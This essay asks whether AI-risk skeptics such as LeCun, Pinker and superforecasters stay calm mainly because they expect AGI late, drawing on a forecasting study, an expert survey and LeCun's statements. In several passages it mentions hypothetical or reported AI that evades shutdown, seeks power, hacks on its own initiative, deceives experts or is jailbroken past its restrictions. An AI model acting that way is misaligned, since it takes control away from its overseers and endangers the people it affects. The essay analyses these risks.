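Alexander's letter also allows a rough test of whether a person's concern changes when their expectations fail. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much. In 2022 language models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not fix such failures. GPT-4 got the sum right. Pinker remained calm, which suggests that low expectations of AI were not his main reason for being calm. However, an opponent selected these remarks, and none of them gives a date for AGI.

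Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has, in effect, an infinite timeline for it. Moving the end date from 2100 to 2300 leaves their risk estimate at zero, so that test can't distinguish them from someone who thinks superintelligence would be safe. Asking what would happen if it arrived in five years might distinguish them, but the first person would have to imagine something they consider nonsense. A better approach is to avoid the word "superintelligence" and ask, for example, how dangerous a system would be if it could plan, persuade and invent better than any company or government using the best other AI available.

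How certain a skeptic is also matters. Suppose someone is 90% sure that superintelligence is impossible. If it is possible, they give it a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 30% chance of causing extinction if it does. Their overall estimate of the extinction risk by 2100 is then 1.5%. Extending the period far beyond 2100 only doubles the estimate to 3%, but convincing them that superintelligence is possible raises the 2100 figure to 15%. They are calm mainly because they think superintelligence will never arrive, rather than because they think it will arrive late. The arrival of AGI might not change their mind, since matching people is not the same as far exceeding them. But their belief would become harder to hold with each further field in which machines clearly surpassed human teams.

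| Skeptic | Stated date | Stated risk | Reasons that expire when AGI arrives | Reasons that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Mouse-level AI no earlier than 2030; a dog-like robot no earlier than 2048; a six-year-old's understanding of people not before 2050 | None among his dated predictions | Machines lack abilities that animals and children have | People will adapt to lesser machines first; for some years, AI will need human hands |
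| Mitchell | None; AGI is harder than it looks | No number; opposed the motion that AI is an existential threat | Narrow success is not general intelligence; machines lack common sense and bodies | A truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None for AGI; large effects over decades | No number; catastrophic misalignment is "speculative" | None directly, but recursive self-improvement would make them less confident | Slow diffusion; limits on AI's power; control without alignment |
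| Pinker | None; doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially | No number; thinks AI may not be so dangerous | AI still fails at some things people find easy | Knowledge requires experiments; intelligence does not supply goals |

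## Do risk estimates change when beliefs about timing change?

In spring 2023, several leading researchers said that machines smarter than people were much closer than they had thought, and that this frightened them. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May. According to TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech*, he told the New York Times he had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. That week he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

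His concern seems to have risen just as sharply. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reported his fear that AI would start setting itself goals such as gaining power. He gave his p(doom) of 10% to 20% after he changed his mind, so we can't say how far it rose. The new date alone could have raised it a great deal if he already thought AGI would be dangerous.

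However, Hinton changed his mind about more than the date. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on *whether* machines would be more intelligent than people. Bengio credits him with an argument comparing digital computers with the brain's analog computation. Identical copies of a digital model can pass on what they have learned directly, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. If Hinton is right, machines will overtake people sooner and end up further ahead. The argument therefore raises both the arrival probability and the conditional risk, and his statements don't show how much each contributed.

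He also doubted that people could stay in control. The Decoder (2023) quoted him as saying that he knew of no examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". That observation was just as true in 2013. If he already believed then that it applied to machines, the obvious explanation for his earlier calm is that he thought such machines were far away. He may also have given the question little thought until it looked urgent.

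Bengio's case is similar, except that his new position doesn't depend on a date. ChatGPT upset his expectations about timing, but he still allows that AGI could take decades. He worries because nobody can rule out an early arrival and nobody knows how to make AGI behave as its developers intend. The second problem was also unsolved before ChatGPT, so it can't by itself explain why he became alarmed when he did. The change in his timeline can explain that, although he says he also learned a lot more about AI safety in the year after he first spoke out.

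Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was the most explicit that distance had kept him from worrying. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he had thought computers could in principle rival human intelligence, but that this had seemed too far off to worry about. By the time of the interview, he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, and the prospect terrified him. Much of his distress was about people becoming insignificant beside machines rather than about extinction.

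These cases show that a shorter timeline can go along with much greater concern. But all three people are well known partly because they warned about AI, and a researcher who moves their AGI estimate twenty years closer and stays calm gets no press coverage. LeCun probably moved his own estimate somewhat closer without becoming more worried, but he is an imperfect counterexample because he never accepted that LLMs had brought AGI nearer.

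### Forecasters who expected similar AI

In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Rosenberg and colleagues summarize, AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, answered the same questions. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, though AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. A five-year difference on one milestone can't easily explain an eightfold difference in extinction risk. But the estimates were not conditional on AGI arriving, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from beliefs about timing and how much from beliefs about danger.

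The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organizers expected the other eleven, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median participant in the more worried group spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side.

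By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but the skeptics' median risk estimate had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The groups gave similar chances of powerful AI arriving by 2100, 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. Dividing the final risk estimates by these chances gives the risk if powerful AI does arrive by then. That risk is at most about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the worried group, so by this measure the arrival date explains none of the gap.

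The groups' estimates for different routes to extinction by 2100 point the same way.

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Skeptics | Worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

The groups differ far more about what AI would do by itself than about what people would do with it. If the skeptics' estimates were low only because they expected capable AI later, all three estimates should be low by roughly the same factor. Timing could still explain some of this pattern, because misuse may require less advanced AI than a takeover and so could happen sooner. But the skeptics also doubted that AI would develop dangerous goals, and that doubt would explain the pattern directly.

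The groups did disagree about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Skeptics thought people might still have to do the remaining tasks for a long time and that robots would lag behind. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group. Three of the eleven skeptics said AI would never displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Bengio gives a reason to expect a much shorter delay. Once a system matches the best human AI researchers, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and he thinks they might get from AGI to superintelligence in months.

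### What would change their minds?

The participants proposed about 250 events that might change their estimates, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants then estimated the chance of each event and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The deadline was 2030 for nearly all the events and 2070 for the one about economic growth. None of the questions covered the risk if AGI arrived in a particular year, but several described unexpectedly fast progress.

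The table gives each group's median answers. The last column gives the expected effect on the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant, allowing for the chance that the event doesn't happen. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants spent about an hour on each of the first three questions and about ten minutes on each of the others.

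| Event | Skeptics' chance of it | Skeptics' risk if it happens | Worried group's chance of it | Worried group's risk if it happens | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% | Narrows by 5% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% | Widens by 1% |
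| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 2% | 0.5% | 43% | 26% | Widens by 5% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 2% | 0.21% | 10% | 30% | Narrows by 2% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient in some major field within a month | 2% | 0.3% | 15% | 32% | Narrows by 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% | Widens by 10% |

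The answer to the question about METR would narrow the gap between the groups the most, mainly because a "no" would reassure the worried group. In one typical pair, the participants began 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly any more. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Weighting the two outcomes by their likelihood gives an average gap only about 1.2 points smaller than the original.

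Growth above 15% a year is the study's closest substitute for learning that powerful AI has arrived early. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.5% with such growth and 0.1% without it, and gave the growth a 2% chance, which implies an overall risk of about 0.11%. If this skeptic adopted the worried group's 43% chance of such growth, the overall risk would rise to 0.27%, closing about 17% of the gap between the groups on a logarithmic scale. If the worried group adopted the skeptics' 2% instead, its estimate would fall from about 22% to 20%, closing only 2% of the gap. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats each group's medians as one person's beliefs, but in both cases timing accounts for a small share of the gap.

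The answers may understate the effect of timing, because the question was about an economic boom, which is also a sign that things have gone well. Ten of the 22 participants thought a boom would mean a higher risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four expected no difference. Those who became less worried reasoned that people must have learned to control very powerful AI, or at least survived its arrival. A question about AGI arriving early, without a boom, might have worried more participants.

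On the questions that participants considered for an hour, evidence of danger affected the skeptics more than growth did. Dangerous abilities raised their median to 1%, and deadly incidents raised it to 1.3%. This difference mostly disappears in the ten-minute forecasts, where an AI that deceived human experts to gain power would have raised the median to 0.22%, almost the same as an AI that wrote better AI. So the skeptics may care more about danger than speed, but the evidence is weak.

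A very low starting estimate also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since otherwise their estimate should already be higher. But a large increase can still be reasonable after a very unlikely event. A skeptic who considered AI takeover possible only with a sudden breakthrough could jump from 0.1% to 20% on seeing one. The median skeptic expected no such jump from any of these events.

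One of the ten-minute questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The skeptics gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their risk estimate to only 0.20%. Something similar has since happened, with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. Even if that response met the description, the median skeptic's estimate would still be low by the worried group's standards.

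### The next thousand years

The study also extended beyond 2100, to a date by which even most skeptics would expect AGI. For this it used the wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being.

| Period | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

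The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median of separate answers. Over the whole period, the skeptics' estimate rises from 7.6% to 30%, while the worried group's rises only from 35% to 40%. The skeptics' fourfold rise suggests that expecting AGI to be far away lowered their estimates for this century.

But this 30% is not comparable with the 0.12% that the skeptics gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100, because most of the rise comes from counting milder outcomes. The groups' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 167. Including milder outcomes by the same date reduces that factor to less than 5, and extending the period by nine centuries reduces it to 1.3.

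Many of those milder outcomes are far less severe than extinction. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the worried group. But the skeptics gave a higher chance than the worried group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI. So they may expect more trouble from AI over the long run without expecting it to kill everyone. The totals for later centuries don't show how much of the added risk is extinction.

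The skeptics' estimates average about 0.10 percentage points of risk a year before 2100, 0.12 in the following century, and 0.02 after that. The yearly figure is therefore highest in the 22nd century and then falls by about four-fifths. If the skeptics thought AI would be dangerous only once it had displaced humans, which they expected around 2450, most of the danger should come after that date. Their long-run estimate is higher largely because it covers a thousand years.

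Some skeptics did rely on AGI being far away. One said their view "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This skeptic thought AGI would take longer to arrive than people expected, then take time to become misaligned, and then take a long time to kill everyone, so an early AGI would remove only the first delay. When the researchers asked for the best skeptical arguments, the skeptics also mentioned the number of steps that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of evidence that AI would want to, and people's ability to solve alignment.

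### How far can we trust these answers?

Answers to conditional questions can change a great deal when people think for longer. The worried group's median estimate of the risk if two deadly AI incidents occurred was 37% when they had about ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had about an hour. The skeptics' estimate rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. One worried participant put the risk after such incidents at 90% and another put it at 6%, presumably because the second expected governments to respond strongly.

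People may also predict their own reactions badly. Worried participants often said that new policies would not change their estimates much, but several lowered them during the project when politicians began paying attention to AI risk. A skeptic could make a similar mistake in the other direction, sincerely saying that an early AGI would not be alarming and then being alarmed when it arrived. The researchers discarded only 2% of the conditional forecasts as logically incoherent, but a coherent forecast can still poorly predict what someone will think.

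The groups were also small and unrepresentative. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from their disagreement how much timelines matter to researchers in general. Most of the skeptics were generalists who doubted long theoretical arguments and thought the world usually changes slowly. LeCun has a particular machine in mind and expects engineers to make it obey. He and Ng share the forecasters' confidence that people can solve control problems, but the study doesn't show how either would answer its questions.

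The skeptical forecasters' estimates also depended on whose views changed. If superforecasters as a group raised their median extinction estimate to at least 5%, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. It would not change if alignment researchers became less worried. Participants probably assumed that people whose judgment they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons. This means that two skeptics could learn that AGI was close and react differently, depending on who told them it was dangerous.

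### Disagreements about control

Field's survey of AI experts compares beliefs about how far away AGI is with beliefs about control. It divides experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average for each profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
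|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers disagreed with academics more about whether AI could be switched off than about whether AGI is too distant to worry about. Industry respondents were slightly less likely than academics to call AGI too distant to worry about, but more likely to call the risks overstated. If people thought the risks were overstated mainly because AGI is distant, industry respondents should have been less likely than academics to think so. But the differences between the two groups are small, and there were fewer than twenty industry respondents.

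Field also drew a network of the most strongly correlated beliefs. It includes whether AI will have its own goals, whether people can turn it off and whether it will try to preserve itself, but not whether AGI is too far away. The two camps therefore seem to disagree mainly about control, although the belief about distance was also highly correlated with others in the survey. Their averages on self-preservation are surprisingly close. Academics mostly leaned towards expecting AI to try to preserve itself, so many of them must either think people could cope with that or not have considered the consequences.

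Some experts may not have considered the conditional risk. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas like it. An expert who has never thought about why a machine might resist shutdown may have no settled estimate of the conditional risk, and an early AGI might lead them to form one. But only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited to take the survey replied. Those who already had an opinion on AI safety may well have been more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

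The most relevant evidence about LeCun himself comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), an analysis of public arguments. It used several language models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The arguments included 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts and mostly differed over forecasts and causal claims. The method covers only what people said, which may not be why they hold their views.

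LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI's capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Timing is therefore part of their disagreement, but Koçak and colleagues count any claim about the future as a forecast, even one without a date. LeCun forecasts, for example, that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will work like spam filters. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. These arguments could hold even if AGI is near, as long as the defenders' AI arrives no later than the attackers'.

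## Would the skeptics' reasons hold if AGI came soon from language models?

LeCun's late date for AGI and his low estimate of its danger both rest partly on his belief that LLMs cannot lead to human-level AI. If he is right, researchers must invent something else before they can build AGI. The misbehaviour of today's models is then poor evidence of how AGI would behave, because AGI would be a different kind of machine. Its designers can also still give it guardrails, since nobody has built it yet.

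A skeptic who gave up this belief would have reason to raise both the probability that AGI arrives and the risk it would pose if it did. If we change only the arrival date when we test the skeptics' reasons, we can miss the second effect.

### How one belief changes both numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at 1% if AGI is a system designed around guardrails and at 15% if it is built on an LLM. The skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will be LLM-based, so the conditional risk is:

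0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.7%

LLMs then improve so much that the skeptic raises the 5% to 60%:

0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 1% = 9.4%

The skeptic's conditional risk is now more than five times as high, although their view of each design is the same as before.

The timeline changes too. If the same news raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 20% to 60%, the overall risk by 2050 rises about seventeenfold, from 0.34% to 5.6%. On a logarithmic scale, the shorter timeline accounts for 39% of the increase and the higher conditional risk for 61%. But both changes come from this person changing their mind about one thing, so the split doesn't show that the timeline matters less to their estimate than the conditional risk.

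The question "How dangerous would AGI be if it came within five years?" is also easy to misinterpret. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways for AGI to arrive this century, 50 involving LLMs and 950 involving new designs. Suppose also that 40 of the LLM routes succeed within five years, because the technology already exists, but only 10 of the others do, because someone has to invent the design first. If AGI comes within five years, there is an 80% chance that it is LLM-based, and the risk in that case of early arrival is 12.2%. A skeptic who still pictures a machine with guardrails will answer 1%. An interviewer therefore has to specify the kind of AGI as well as the date.

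How much a person learns from today's incidents also depends on whether they think LLMs lead to AGI. Suppose several people double their estimate for LLM-based AGI from 15% to 30% after the Hugging Face break-in, and leave the other estimate at 1%.

| Chance that AGI is LLM-based | Conditional risk before the incident | Conditional risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 2.45% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
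| 60% | 9.4% | 18.4% |

The person in the top row adds less than one percentage point and the person in the bottom row adds nine, even though they agree about what the incident showed. LeCun's lack of concern about rogue agents may therefore have more to do with where he thinks AGI will come from than with how he interprets the incidents.

### What LeCun says about controlling LLMs

LeCun has never put a probability on the danger from an LLM-based AGI, but he has said for years that nobody can reliably control LLMs. In his Harvard slides of March 2024, he wrote that LLMs "are not controllable", that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and that LLMs cannot approach human-level intelligence. He still called them uncontrollable at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. At Davos in January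 2026, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *The LLM Revolution Is Over, Physical AI Is Coming* (2026). French Tech Journal's interview summary, *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, reports that he considers them intrinsically unsafe.

One of his reasons is that LLMs can't predict the results of their actions. He asked an audience in Seoul how, without this ability, anyone could be sure that a system would act in ways that are "proper or safe or will accomplish the task" (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)). He used this one flaw to explain both why LLMs are unsafe and why they are not capable enough.

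His other reason is that developers cannot fine-tune a model, or train it further to improve its behaviour, on every question. In an interview published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he said that developers can train a model on common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, so there are always uncommon questions that the training did not cover. He was talking about nonsensical answers, but the same gap matters for safety because people can search for uncovered prompts that make a model misbehave.

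LeCun seemed to contradict all this at the Seoul event on 12 October 2026, where 박 reported him as saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. But according to another account of the event, *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) in the Chinese finance portal JRJ, he also acknowledged that users can get round an LLM's restrictions with particular prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain its behaviour completely. Together, the two reports describe a consistent position, that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer but doesn't rule them out. LeCun was arguing against calls to slow AI development, so he had a reason to stress that fine-tuning helps.

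Whether "rarer" is good enough depends on what the system can do. If fine-tuning prevents 99.9% of harmful actions, an AGI with 10,000 opportunities to cause serious harm will still cause it about ten times. People could survive those failures if they were able to correct them, but they might not if one failure took away their ability to correct the rest.

### Which of LeCun's arguments would still apply?

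LeCun's main safety argument would not cover an LLM-based AGI. It depends on a planner that predicts the outcome of each plan and rejects any that break a guardrail, and his complaint about LLMs is that they don't work this way.

Developers could build a partial substitute. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which an LLM generates many candidate answers and a separate neural network rates them and picks the best. The second network could also reject dangerous candidates. LeCun calls this generate-and-rate method a very primitive form of search, since it compares strings of text without predicting what would happen in the world. The second network would have to recognise harm from the text alone, and generating more candidates would give it more chances to make a mistake.

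His claim that fear of a takeover is a projection of human nature would also be weaker. It is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a machine built from scratch must share our instincts. But he describes LLMs in his Harvard slides as mimicking the behaviours in their training data, and people wrote much of that data. A model could learn to act like someone who wants power, or who resists being switched off, by imitating people who do. The behaviour would not come from an evolved drive, but that might make little difference to anyone trying to stop the model.

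Sandboxing would still apply, because engineers can isolate any kind of software. But if AGI came soon from LLMs, companies like OpenAI would run it, and LeCun's comments to Forlini about their sandboxes give little reason to expect those sandboxes to prevent a disaster.

He also made an argument in Seoul that doesn't depend on the design. According to JRJ, he thinks AI may eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, because they usually have more resources than attackers and can share information more openly. But he was talking about the long run, and an early AGI might arrive before defenders gained that advantage.

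An LLM-based AGI might also need people to do physical work for some time. At a 2026 summit, LeCun said that LLMs were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)). While it needed people, the AGI would have a reason to keep them alive, and they would have a way to obstruct it. But an AGI could speed up robotics research, so this protection might not last long.

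LeCun also expects people to stay in charge of machines smarter than they are. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss", and at Davos he compared superintelligent assistants to politicians' staff, who are often smarter than the politicians. But staff depend on their employer for wages and have to obey the same laws. The comparison holds only if the machines are obedient, and LeCun says nobody can guarantee that with an LLM.

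According to Alliancy, the reason LeCun gave at Sciences Po in September for not fearing LLMs was simply that they are far from surpassing humans. If an LLM became AGI, this reason would be about to fail, and his statements about control would apply to a very powerful system. He could still expect people to recover from whatever went wrong, but to stay as unconcerned as he is now, he would probably have to decide that LLMs were easier to control than he has been saying.

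### Why Marcus and Ng would react differently

Marcus agrees with LeCun that LLMs are far from AGI and hard to control. In July 2025, Marcus wrote that "building alignment through training data alone is a mess". He didn't see how it could ever work unless systems could represent moral principles and reason about them. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that any alignment plan that relies on the internet not being stupid is terrible. But he noted that most leading LLMs did not share Grok's antisemitic and violent tendencies, at least without deliberate jailbreaking. Ordinary training evidently does some good, though nobody knows how much it would do in a more capable system.

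For Marcus, the belief that LLMs won't become AGI does not make their faults irrelevant, because he expects even weak systems to cause disasters.

An early AGI built on an LLM would still remove some of his reasons for hope. It would leave less time to prepare than he was counting on, and any better approach to alignment would come too late to shape the first such system. The liability rules, audits and treaties he recommends would apply to any design, but governments need time to agree on them. His main remaining argument would be that people are too resourceful and too widely spread to wipe out. That argument doesn't depend on the design either, so his estimate of catastrophe would probably rise more than his p(doom) of about 3%.

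Ng's argument that the risk is low because engineers repeatedly find and fix faults applies to LLMs as much as to other AI systems. It may even apply better to LLMs, because engineers already have years of experience with their faults and would have to relearn some of it for an unfamiliar architecture. In his Senate estimate, Ng also relied on AI systems having already learned that people want them to behave well. LLMs learn this from human writing, but a machine trained mostly on video might not learn it.

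Someone who reasons this way could reverse the numbers in the example and put the risk at 1% for an LLM-based AGI and 15% for an unfamiliar design. Ng's own figures are far lower. When the chance that AGI is LLM-based goes from 5% to 60%, this person's conditional risk falls from 14.3% to 6.6%. The overall risk by 2050 still rises, from 2.9% to 4%, if the chance of AGI by then goes from 20% to 60% as before. So the same advance in LLMs could lead both skeptics to expect AGI sooner, but one to think it more dangerous and the other to think it safer.

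### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's case against LLMs begins with the difference between text and the physical world. He told Manyika that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He thinks models that try to predict each frame in detail work poorly, so he designed JEPA to ignore unpredictable details.

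LeCun also compares how much data an LLM and a child take in. His Harvard slides put a typical LLM's training text at 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 1.1 quadrillion bytes, more than 50 times the LLM's training text. The comparison shows how much text leaves out, but bytes are a crude measure of what anyone learns. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind also grow up to be intelligent.

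The most contested part of LeCun's case is his calculation that small errors ruin long answers. It ignores a model's ability to correct itself. The blogger jyesawtellrickson, in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, found that models sometimes correct themselves, but not always. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one reader accepts that a model may often encounter text unlike its training data but denies that its answers must then be incoherent or false.

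Since then, models have become much better at long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure much beyond 16 hours. If a long task took a million tokens and any wrong token ruined it, a model would have to average fewer than 0.7 errors per million tokens to succeed half the time. It is more likely that models notice and fix many of their mistakes.

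They have also improved on problems that were meant to stay hard. The best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score was 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

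LeCun can reply that most of these gains are in areas where he accepts that LLMs do well. He told Wired, according to The News International, that LLMs were "becoming really good at generating code" but that this would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In Seoul he said that coding and mathematics involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. He pointed out that AI can prove theorems, while robots still can't do chores that a ten-year-old manages without training. Marcus isn't persuaded either. He titled a May 2026 essay "Misplaced panic over AI progress", and in September he disputed that Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026).

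However, LeCun did not always make an exception for mathematics. His 2024 Harvard slides list "reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for, along with using tools such as search engines and calculators. ARC-AGI-3 also fits his reply less well, because a system has to work out environments it has not seen before. Astra's score does depend heavily on the software around the model, and it reached 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. LeCun might say that such a system is no longer a pure LLM, as he does of models combined with search. If such a system became AGI, he could claim he had been right about LLMs, but that would not make it any safer if it had been built without his guardrails.

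The two sides also mean different things by human-level AI. A system that could do any office job but not clear a dinner table would fail LeCun's favourite test. The ability to do office work may matter more for estimating the risk of extinction, because breaking into computers, persuading people and designing pathogens are mostly intellectual work. Carrying out some of the resulting plans would still require physical work.

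A skeptic can therefore accept all the measurements and still doubt that LLMs lead to AGI. Someone who gives that a 5% chance, and thinks the recent gains are three times as likely if it is true as if it is false, should move to about 14%. With the original risks of 15% and 1%, that gives a conditional risk of 2.9%. To become 60% confident that LLMs lead to AGI, the skeptic would need evidence nearly 30 times as likely if they do as if they don't. Success at hard mathematics should change the view of a skeptic who expected LLMs to fail at it more than the view of one who always thought mathematics was easy for machines.

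These measurements count against LeCun's belief that LLMs can't become very capable, but much less against his belief that nobody can reliably control them. When a program fails a test, the model can use the failure to correct its mistake and try again, but a harmful action that works may produce no error message. Someone who comes to think LLMs can become very capable, but still thinks nobody can reliably control them, has more reason to worry than someone who never held either of LeCun's beliefs.

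According to French Tech Journal, LeCun expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different kind of AI. If companies are still relying on LLMs by then, he will have been wrong about the industry, but not necessarily about LLMs. At Sciences Po he described the companies as stuck in a trench, with none able to leave the dominant approach for fear of falling behind.
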